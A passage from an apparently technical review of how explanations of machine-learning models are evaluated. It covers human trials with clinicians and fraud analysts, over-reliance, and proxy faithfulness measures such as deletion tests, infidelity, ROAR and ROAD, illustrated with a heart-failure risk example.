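| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, LIME's on personal records and Prototype's in the counterfactual test, were statistically significant at the 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons, so I would treat both as tentative.

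The students also saw every example and every question twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gains may have come from practice. But practice should have raised scores about equally for all the methods, so it does not easily explain why LIME did so much better than Composite on personal records.

The students also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed the reasons for the output. Composite was among the best rated on both kinds of data, although it had no clear effect on accuracy. Hase and Bansal then compared ratings with correct answers in the counterfactual test. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for personal records was nearly the same. Ratings may therefore be a weak indicator of whether an explanation helps people predict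 outputs, or no indicator at all.

One of their failures shows how an explanation can be correct and still not help. The model had classified a review as positive, and Anchor's rule was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The altered version had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and did not indicate what the model would do. After seeing explanations, the students got only seven of 13 answers about this review right. Researchers still use the counterfactual test. For example, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to explanations of language models, which a later section covers.

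### Deciding with the model's help

A clinician who can predict a model perfectly may still not know when to disregard it. Explanation Y lets her predict that the model will give 0.95, but she also needs to know whether 0.95 is a sensible estimate for this patient. A usefulness trial tests whether an explanation helps people make such decisions. The researcher gives them their real task, or something close to it, under three conditions: unaided, with the model's output, and with the output plus an explanation. The researcher then measures their accuracy and speed.

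The output-only condition separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The prediction therefore raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and the further 0.8-point gain with the heatmap was not statistically significant.

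A trial must also include cases where the model is wrong. If the model is always right, anything that makes clinicians agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, and a false but persuasive explanation will raise it as much as a true one. When the model is wrong, the same persuasion leads to over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have been better.

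Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, give a version of this definition for numerical estimates. A participant over-relies if she follows the model when its estimate is worse than hers, and under-relies if she ignores it when its estimate is better. Reliance is appropriate in the remaining cases. They measure how far she moves towards the model with the weight of advice:

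weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a participant first estimates 200 days, the model gives 220 and she settles on 213, the weight she gave the model's estimate is (213 − 200)/(220 − 200) = 0.65. A weight of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the model's. A high weight is good only if the model's estimate was closer to the truth than her first one.

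Some researchers also include explanations they know are wrong, as Tajgardoon did in his rating study. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases without being told that the researchers had shuffled the features and their contributions in the explanations. If clinicians do equally well with real and shuffled explanations, any benefit cannot come from the content of the explanations.

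### Fraud analysts and biased models

Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran a three-condition trial in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021).

All the payments were real, dated from November 2019, and half were fraudulent. The company's model had given uncertain results for them, since those are the payments that analysts review. The analysts judged 200 payments from the payment data alone, 200 with the model's risk score added, and 300 with the score and an explanation from each of three methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is for models built from decision trees.

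| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | False alarms | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

With the score, the analysts worked a quarter faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, a drop that is significant only at the 10% threshold that Jesus and colleagues used (p = 0.08). Explanations seem to have reversed some of this loss, since accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A trial without the score-only condition would have shown only that analysts did slightly worse with the score and explanations than with neither,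 and its readers would probably have blamed the explanations. The conditions with explanations came last, so the analysts had had more practice by then. Of the three explanation methods, the analysts rated TreeInterpreter most favourably on a questionnaire but were least accurate with it.

A trial with three participants cannot show much about analysts in general. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician judged two cases unaided, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary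 colleague. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital physicians, reports that 226 of them saw heatmaps with the predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone. In three of the six cases with a model, the model was biased by design. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older.

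The clinicians were right 73% of the time unaided. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them (Gotkine, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*). The 2.3-point improvement with heatmaps (the figures do not subtract exactly because of rounding) was not significant.

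These heatmaps were good explanations in that they exposed the fault. For the age-based model they highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of old age, and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Sarah Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Explanation Y could fail in the same way. It lists the hospital code with a weight of 0.30, but a clinician still has to notice the entry, realise that it is no reason to expect a death and lower her estimate. The cases were written descriptions in a survey, and clinicians with a patient in front of them may look harder but may also have less time.

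### Trials from 2025 and 2026

In most later trials, explanations add a little to the benefit of the model's output. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists classified 16 images as melanomas or harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when the system also gave its reasons in words and marked the regions they referred to. The difference was statistically significant, but on 16 images it amounts to roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The dermatologists always saw the images without explanations first, so seeing them again may also have helped.

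Nicolson and colleagues had ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when the model also explained its estimate by showing similar parts of earlier images. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit because it had few participants and its statistical test ignored that the same people took part in every stage. Clinicians took 17.2 seconds per image with the estimate alone and 19.6 with the explanation, which was not a statistically significant difference either.

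The effect of explanations varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. In Chanda's trial, 34 dermatologists improved with explanations, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same, though some of this is luck because the comparison used only 16 images. In Nicolson's trial, one participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Neither experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. Participants who called the explanations helpful after the task tended to be those whose errors had shrunk. This is some evidence in favour of ratings, but it comes from only ten people, and nobody could have used ratings collected after the task to decide in advance who should get explanations.

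In the same trial, explanations did not significantly change reliance. Participants relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so ignoring it harmed their accuracy more than following it did. With explanations, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance. Participants became slightly more confident in their estimates, but by the end of the study they were less comfortable with using such a model in their practice.

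The largest recent effect comes from written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked unaided. The others had help from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, which gave a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with the unaided group, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the single diagnosis, 2.5 points higher with the list and 12.2 points higher with the reasoning. Only the 12.2-point difference was statistically significant. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with the reasoning than with the single diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

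Part of that advantage may come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. It got 80% of the cases right that way, against 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference, and the reasoning group still did better. But when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where help made the most difference.

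They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When both the diagnosis and its justification were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 80.0% of cases with the list, 30.4% with the reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. Over-reliance was much more common with the list, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set, and the reasoning gave no more protection than the single diagnosis. Radiologists in all three groups rated the help about equally useful, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the problem with the list.

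Little of the published evidence is strong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight is the neurosurgeons' trial, in which the heatmaps added nothing significant. Another is a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust, but such ratings are not evidence that the explanations would improve their decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust was well matched to the system's competence. In three of those 11, clinicians still sometimes over-relied on the system or showed similar biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

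A hospital that buys a diagnostic model should therefore expect any gain in accuracy to come mostly from the model's output rather than from its explanations. It should not count on explanations to keep clinicians from being misled by the model's mistakes, since in the trials that tested this directly, they helped little or not at all.

### Real tasks and simplified ones

Usefulness trials take a lot of time and effort, which keeps them small and delays their results. Jesus and colleagues limited two of their conditions to 200 payments because the analysts had little time to spare, and Spitzer and colleagues published their results on GPT-4 three years after the model's release. The results are also specific to the task tested. A trial of heatmaps for pneumonia gives little guidance on how to explain a drug dose, and a hospital that replaces its model may have to run a new trial.

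Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argue for simplified tasks that fit the purpose of the explanation. They think the usual task, predicting the model's output, is often the wrong one. They cite Buçinca and colleagues (2020), who found that such tests poorly predict success in real tasks, because they do not capture what users need explained or how they process explanations. Someone who makes decisions with a model's help needs to know when it is likely to err, so Liao and colleagues suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. For the heart-failure model, a researcher could show clinicians 20 outputs with explanations, half of them for patients whose predicted risk comes mainly from the hospital code, and ask which they would distrust. This would take an afternoon, and clinicians who read Y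 should do far better than those who read X.

Liao and colleagues surveyed specialists in explainable AI and online workers to learn which properties matter for which purpose. This is a reasonable start, but it relies on people's opinions of what would help them, which can be wrong for the same reasons as ratings. Simplified tasks have another weakness. Clinicians will look for untrustworthy outputs when a researcher asks them to, but nobody asks them in ordinary work. Jabbour's trial illustrates the problem, because its clinicians had heatmaps that pointed to the fault and still followed the model.

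Researchers can save still more by replacing the participants with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a small model that learns to do the participant's task from examples, with or without explanations. On Hase and Bansal's personal records, after 16 training examples, it predicted the outputs with 82.3% accuracy without explanations, 89.2% with Anchor and 94.2% with LIME. The students had reached 70.7%, 75.8% and 81.9%. The matching order is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because the software did only the forward test, while the students' figures match Hase and Bansal's results for both tests combined. The software also shows only whether an explanation contains usable information. It does not reproduce human fatigue or the mistake of taking a long list for a complete one, so it could not have predicted the radiologists' over-reliance.

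Simplified tasks are good enough for choosing between explanation methods during development, when a wrong choice has minor consequences. A claim that explanations improve diagnosis needs a trial with clinicians, so the staged schemes described in a later section test usefulness last.

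## Proxy measures that remove features and watch the model

A computer can compare explanations X and Y in a fraction of a second, without any clinicians. It deletes features from the patient's record in the order of importance given by each explanation, and recalculates the risk after each deletion. If the explanation correctly identifies the features the model relies on, the risk should fall quickly. Clinicians' expectations don't affect this measure, whereas matching those expectations was X's main advantage in the rating studies. But the model requires a value for every feature, so a researcher who removes one must replace it with another value.

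### Selectivity

Selectivity is how fast the model's output falls when a researcher removes features in the order of importance the explanation gives. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial, sets out the procedure:

1. Record the model's output for the complete input.
2. Remove the feature with the highest attribution and record the output again.
3. Repeat until no features are left.
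4. Plot the outputs and calculate the area under the curve.
5. Average the result over many inputs.

For the heart-failure patient, removing a feature means setting it to 0, and the mean of the five outputs can stand in for the area. X's order is ejection fraction, age, creatinine, hospital code. Y's order is ejection fraction, hospital code, then age and creatinine in either order, since they are tied and have equal weights.

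| | All features | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | None left | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's order | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Y's order | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

Y has the better score because the output falls faster in its order. Y's order removes the largest weights first, so its score of 0.39 is the lowest possible. A random order would average 0.50, so X does better than chance even though it hides the second most important feature. A researcher who compared X only with a random order would report a modest success.

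Selectivity depends only on the order of the attributions, not their size. An explanation that gave the ejection fraction 0.70, the hospital code 0.10, and age and creatinine 0.05 each would also score 0.39, although all four numbers are wrong.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to colour photographs. They removed small square regions in order of importance and calculated the area over the curve:

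AOPC = average over images of [1/(L + 1)] × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed from k = 0 to L

Here L is the number of removal steps, x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k removals, and f is the model's score for the class it predicted. AOPC is the starting output minus the mean output, so higher is better. X scores 0.95 − 0.47 = 0.48 and Y scores 0.56.

The researchers tested three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 images from each of three collections. In each image they replaced 100 regions, 15.7% of the area, with random colours, and they repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels, did best on all three collections. Several of the researchers had helped to develop that method, but they note that the test does not rely on the method's own rules.

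Sensitivity heatmaps, which show how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, did worse than a random order on one image collection. The network had been trained on a different collection, and Samek and colleagues think its behaviour on these less familiar images explains the result. Removal tests have a similar problem, because they also give the model images unlike those it was trained on.

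### Insertion tests

An insertion test starts with a blank input and restores the features, most important first. The output should rise quickly. *RISE* (2018) proposed insertion and deletion as a pair of tests for image models, and its deletion test is selectivity applied to pixels.

For the heart-failure patient, restoring features in X's order raises the output from 0.05 to 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.95, a mean of 0.53. Y's order gives a mean of 0.61, which is better. The two tests must agree here because restoring a feature in this model raises the output by exactly as much as removing it lowered it. They may disagree in a neural network, where the effect of one region can depend on the others.

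*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharply focused heatmaps tend to score better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion, because scattered patches restore more secondary information. It recommends deletion because that test starts near the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one.

Some developers now train explanation methods to score well on these tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes one trained directly on deletion and insertion scores. Its scores on both should be high, but they are no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. If the tests have a flaw, training will favour explanations that exploit it, so such methods also need to be checked with a different measure.

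### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that takes the size of the attributions into account. They compare the change in output that an explanation predicts with the change that actually occurs:

infidelity = average over I of (I · Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

- x is the input, here the patient's four features.
- f is the model, so f(x) is its output for the patient, 0.95.
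- I is the perturbation, a list of the amounts to subtract from each feature. The researcher draws it at random according to a rule chosen beforehand.
- Φ is the list of attributions.
- I · Φ multiplies each attribution by the amount subtracted from that feature and adds up the results. This is the fall in output that the explanation predicts.
- f(x) − f(x − I) is the fall that occurs when the model runs on the altered input.

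Squaring the difference makes errors in both directions count. A perfect explanation scores 0.

Suppose the rule removes one of the four features, each with equal probability. Y predicts every fall correctly, so it scores 0. X's errors are 0.10 for the ejection fraction, 0.15 for age, 0.05 for creatinine and −0.30 for the hospital code. The average of their squares is about 0.031, and the hospital code accounts for 72% of it.

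Now suppose the rule removes all four features at once. X predicts a fall of 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.90, which is exactly what happens, so X also scores 0 because its errors cancel out. Yeh and colleagues show that with a single fixed perturbation of this kind, an explanation has the lowest possible infidelity if and only if it satisfies attribution completeness, an axiom that the next section covers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, also notes that methods that satisfy the axiom trivially pass a test of the total.

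The choice of perturbation also affects which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the perturbation is a tiny change to one feature, the best possible explanation is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature. If the perturbation removes one feature at a time, the best explanation is occlusion, which blanks out each part of the input in turn and records the change in the output. If it removes random groups of features with certain probabilities, the best explanation is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. A researcher who reports that SHAP has the lowest infidelity may therefore have shown only that the perturbations suited SHAP.

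For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches rather than scattered pixels, since the pixels around a single missing pixel reveal most of what it showed. They also warn against mixing attributions that give a slope with those that give a feature's whole contribution. If a model added 0.002 to the risk for each year of age, the slope would be 0.002, but the contribution for an 80-year-old would be 0.16. The formula above uses slopes, so a researcher has to adjust it for contributions. For the heart-failure patient, the slope and the contribution are the same because all her features equal 1.

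### Unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary image model is not trained on photographs with half their pixels blacked out. If its output falls on such a photograph, the missing pixels may have been important, or the model may be failing because the input is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made this ambiguity the central objection to removal tests and measured how serious it is.

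They used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and a standard network that classified 76.68% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53% accuracy. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still present, and most of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on damaged images.

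A smaller experiment showed that removing features without retraining the model can make a bad ranking look good. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the 12 useless ones first. This is the worst possible ranking, yet without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features.

The heart-failure formula doesn't have this problem because its weights apply to any combination of features, but a neural network trained on the same patients might. If everyone from the coded hospital was over 75, setting age to 0 and leaving the hospital code at 1 would create a patient unlike any in the training data. The network's output for that patient could be almost anything.

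Unfamiliarity can make comparisons between methods unfair because it may lower some methods' curves more than others. One heatmap might lead researchers to remove a compact area and another to remove thousands of scattered dots, and one kind of damage may disrupt the network much more than the other.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) measured how far the altered images were from the network's training images. Deletion tests got 80% of their score from images still fairly similar to the training images, while insertion tests got 80% of theirs from images very unlike them. This supports the preference for deletion in *Making Sense of Dependence*. But insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion when the replacement value changed. Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading, because insertion gives the best scores to whichever heatmap most quickly turns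 a strange image back into a recognisable one.

### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The researcher calculates attributions for every training and test image, then replaces the 10% of pixels ranked most important in each image with the average colour. She trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, measures its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeats the process with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced. Because each new network has learned from altered images, they should no longer lower its accuracy just by being unfamiliar. A sharp fall in accuracy then suggests that the attributions found informative pixels. On the artificial data with 16 features, accuracy under ROAR correctly did not fall until the 12 useless features had been removed.

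The ROAR experiments used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), with five networks trained for each condition. They also included two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel filter, which marks edges in an image. Any useful explanation method should beat both.

Three widely used methods did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal: gradient heatmaps, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one). They also did no better than the Sobel filter. SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps from several noisy copies of an image, did not help either. Two similar methods, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than chance.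 Hooker and colleagues could not explain why such a small change made so much difference.

This result conflicts with findings from another measure of faithfulness, infidelity, which is lower when an explanation is more faithful. Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing explanations, with a procedure that includes SmoothGrad as a special case, lowered infidelity in most of their experiments. But plain SmoothGrad does no better under ROAR than a single heatmap, and sometimes does worse, so the two measures cannot both be capturing the same property.

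In their cardiac review, Salih and colleagues list "Selectivity or RemOve And Retrain (ROAR)" as a single proxy measure, defined as the change in accuracy when the top features are removed. But only ROAR involves retraining. It tracks the accuracy of a series of new models on a whole dataset, while selectivity tracks one model's output for individual inputs. Hooker and colleagues' experiment with random pixels shows how much the results can differ, so readers who find either name in a cardiac study need to know whether the researchers trained new models.

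Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, some of them for a variant that keeps the top pixels and removes the rest, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repetitions. These 120 runs were too many to do on ImageNet, so the researchers used CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny. In medicine, *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) used ROAR on brain recordings from autistic and typically developing people. The study removed features according to each group's average attributions and compared the results with random removal. Averaging simplifies the test, but the result then applies to the group's explanation rather than to any one person's.

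### Objections to retraining

*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR uses a retrained model instead of the one that needed explaining, while AOPC tests one particular model. ROAR is more a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, and a bad model may use other features.

Correlated features make the difference larger. Suppose that the coded hospital takes only patients over 75, and that almost every patient over 75 in the data goes there. Age and the hospital code carry nearly the same information. Removing the top two features according to X takes out the ejection fraction and age, so the retrained model uses the hospital code instead of age. Removing the top two according to Y takes out the ejection fraction and the hospital code, so the retrained model uses age. Accuracy is about the same in both cases, so ROAR cannot distinguish X from Y at this level of removal,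 even though the original model gives the hospital code three times the weight of age and X assigns the code no weight.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limitations but reply that if accuracy does fall, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. Testing at several levels should also reveal a group of redundant features, because accuracy will drop suddenly when the last of them is removed. This would help a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the data, but not a hospital that wants to know whether its present model relies on the code.

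Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified a further problem with ROAR. They imagine a model that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap highlights the object, so ROAR replaces the object with a uniform patch. The retrained network can then learn that a patch on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays high, and the good heatmap gets a very poor score.

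The class has leaked through the mask, which is the pattern of removed pixels. Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

information about the class in the altered image = feature information + mask information − mitigator

Feature information is what someone who already knows the mask can learn about the class from the remaining pixels, and it is the only part the test should measure. Mask information is what can be learned about the class from the mask alone. The mitigator is what someone who has already seen the altered image could still learn about the class from the mask. If the removed pixels all have the same obvious colour, anyone can read the mask from the image, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full.

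Leakage may help explain why some methods did worse than chance in Hooker and colleagues' experiment. When a heatmap traces an object's outline, the pattern of removed pixels still shows the object's shape, whereas a random mask gives no information about the class.

### Removing pixels without leaving a trace

Rong and colleagues' alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the mask hard to see. It estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours by solving a set of linear equations, and adds a little noise so that the filled areas do not look unnaturally smooth. The original model then classifies the altered images.

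They found that retraining no longer changed the results significantly once they filled the gaps this way. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. Researchers can remove the most important pixels first and look for a fast drop in accuracy, or remove the least important first and look for a slow one. Earlier tests often ranked methods differently depending on the order, but the two rankings agree much better with ROAD.

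ROAD avoids two of the objections to ROAR because it tests the original model and hides the mask. Without retraining, the model also can't learn to use a correlated feature in place of a removed one. But filling a gap from neighbouring pixels restores some of the information the test was supposed to remove, and it restores more when the gap is a single pixel than when it is a large area. Blurry heatmaps could therefore have an advantage, since they mark large areas for removal.

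*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry attributions in both ROAR and ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) proposed a method that did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth heatmaps, and when they smoothed their own, the difference disappeared. Smoothing added no information about the model, so a small lead on either test is weak evidence that one method is more faithful than another.

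### The choice of replacement value

Every test in this section must replace the removed features with something. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 explanation methods on an ImageNet network, using over 2,000 images and several kinds of replacement. Some replacements were constant values, such as black or the average colour. Others added noise, shuffled or averaged the pixels in the area, or kept only part of the image's frequency content. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed considerably with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a replacement that suits it.

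The best-scoring explanation method provably depends on how the researcher removes features, even with a linear model, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by the feature's weight multiplied by its value. Methods that rank features by this product, including integrated gradients and occlusion, then get the best possible deletion score. If the researcher adds random noise to the features instead, the average change depends on the weight alone. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank features by weight, then get the best score.

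The choice of replacement value can also reverse the result for X and Y. Suppose 90% of the patients in the data come from the coded hospital, and the researcher replaces each feature with its average instead of 0.

| Feature | Average in the data | Fall when set to 0 | Fall when set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Age over 75 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
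| Raised creatinine | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Hospital code | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

In X's order the output now goes 0.95, 0.75, 0.69, 0.62 and 0.59, a mean of 0.72. In Y's order the mean is 0.73, so X scores slightly better. The hospital code hardly matters in this version of the test because nearly every patient has it.

Both replacements are valid, but they measure different things. Setting the code to 0 shows how much this patient's predicted risk depends on it, while setting it to the average shows how much it distinguishes her from other patients. A hospital checking whether its model relies on the code needs the first test. The second also uses impossible patients, because no one can have a value of 0.9 for the code. Explanation methods have their own reference values. SHAP usually compares a patient with a sample of other patients, so its explanations will tend to do better in a test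 that draws its replacements from a similar sample.

For images, a good replacement should remove information and still leave the image similar to those the model was trained on. Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacements did both. With most of them, the network assigned some class with high confidence even when the replacement filled the whole image, so the blank image was not neutral. They propose generating a replacement image for each network so that the features in its second-to-last layer are all zero. This improved the trade-off but did not remove it, and it means that two networks would no longer be tested with the same replacement.

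*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) recommends inpainting, in which software fills the gap with realistic content, and discards results that turn the image into an unrelated class. Picard and colleagues tried an inpainting model and found that it did not solve the problem. One likely difficulty is that if a dog's head is removed, good inpainting software may draw another head.

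In medical images, researchers can often replace a feature with something more natural, because they know what healthy tissue would look like. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), a review, describes how researchers painted over multiple sclerosis lesions in scans to make them look like healthy tissue. *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) makes a heatmap by swapping patches between brain scans and recording how much the model's output changes. To measure selectivity, the researchers made a second map by replacing everything except one patch. Replacing an important patch should change the output a lot, and keeping only that patch should change it little, so they looked for a negative correlation between the two maps. A swapped patch looks more like a real brain than a black square does, although its edges may not line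 up with the surrounding tissue.

### Tables of patient data

Most of this research uses photographs, and its solutions do not always work for tables. ROAD, for example, estimates a missing pixel from the pixels next to it, but in a table the column next to creatinine, a marker of kidney function, may have nothing to do with the kidneys. In *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 papers on evaluating explanations for tables. They note that several groups had adapted a removal test from images or text, and that its results often changed with its settings. A good score may therefore depend more on the settings than on the quality of the explanation.

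*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a measure called Faithfulness Estimate. In its simplest form, the researcher replaces each feature separately and calculates the correlation between the attributions and the changes in output, which runs from −1 to 1, with higher being better. X scores 0.40 and Y scores 1 when the replacement is 0, but X scores 0.94 and Y scores 0.62 when the replacements are the averages from the table above. A paper that reported only the scores for the averages would recommend X, which hides the hospital code, and its results would show no sign of a problem.

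Researchers can guard against this by repeating a test with different replacements. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests on 30 sales series, chosen at random from 174,685, and repeated them with five random draws of the background data. The gap ranged from 0.216 to 0.263 in the deletion test and from 0.269 to 0.284 in the insertion test. All the results were statistically significant, so the conclusion does not depend on a single draw. But all five draws supplied the same kind of replacement, and in the heart-failure example the verdict changed only when the kind of replacement changed, from zeros to averages.

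The sales study claims faithfulness for the method across a population of series, not for each explanation, because the results varied a good deal between series. Likewise, a method with an excellent average score can still give a misleading explanation for the patient a clinician is treating.

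## Proxy measures based on axioms, stability and randomisation

The results of removal tests can reverse when a researcher picks a different replacement value. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that a bad score can come from the damaged input, a faulty model or a faulty explanation method, and that none of the tests they considered could separate these causes. They therefore wrote down rules that every attribution method should obey and worked out mathematically which methods obey them.

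### The sensitivity axiom and attribution completeness

The rules compare the input with a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features. For images this is usually a black picture. For the heart-failure model it can be a patient with none of the four features, whose predicted risk is 0.05. If x is the input, x′ the baseline, f the model and aᵢ the attribution of feature i, the two main axioms are:

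- Sensitivity axiom: if x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then aᵢ ≠ 0.
- Attribution completeness: a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

A companion to the sensitivity axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the model does not depend on. Salih and colleagues list both rules under "sensitivity". They word the sensitivity axiom itself as a comparison of two identical models whose inputs differ in one feature, which is the same as running one model on two inputs.

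For the patient with all four features, f(x) − f(x′) is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The attributions in X and Y each add up to 0.90, so both satisfy attribution completeness. The sensitivity axiom doesn't apply to her because she differs from the baseline in four features, so neither axiom rules out X.

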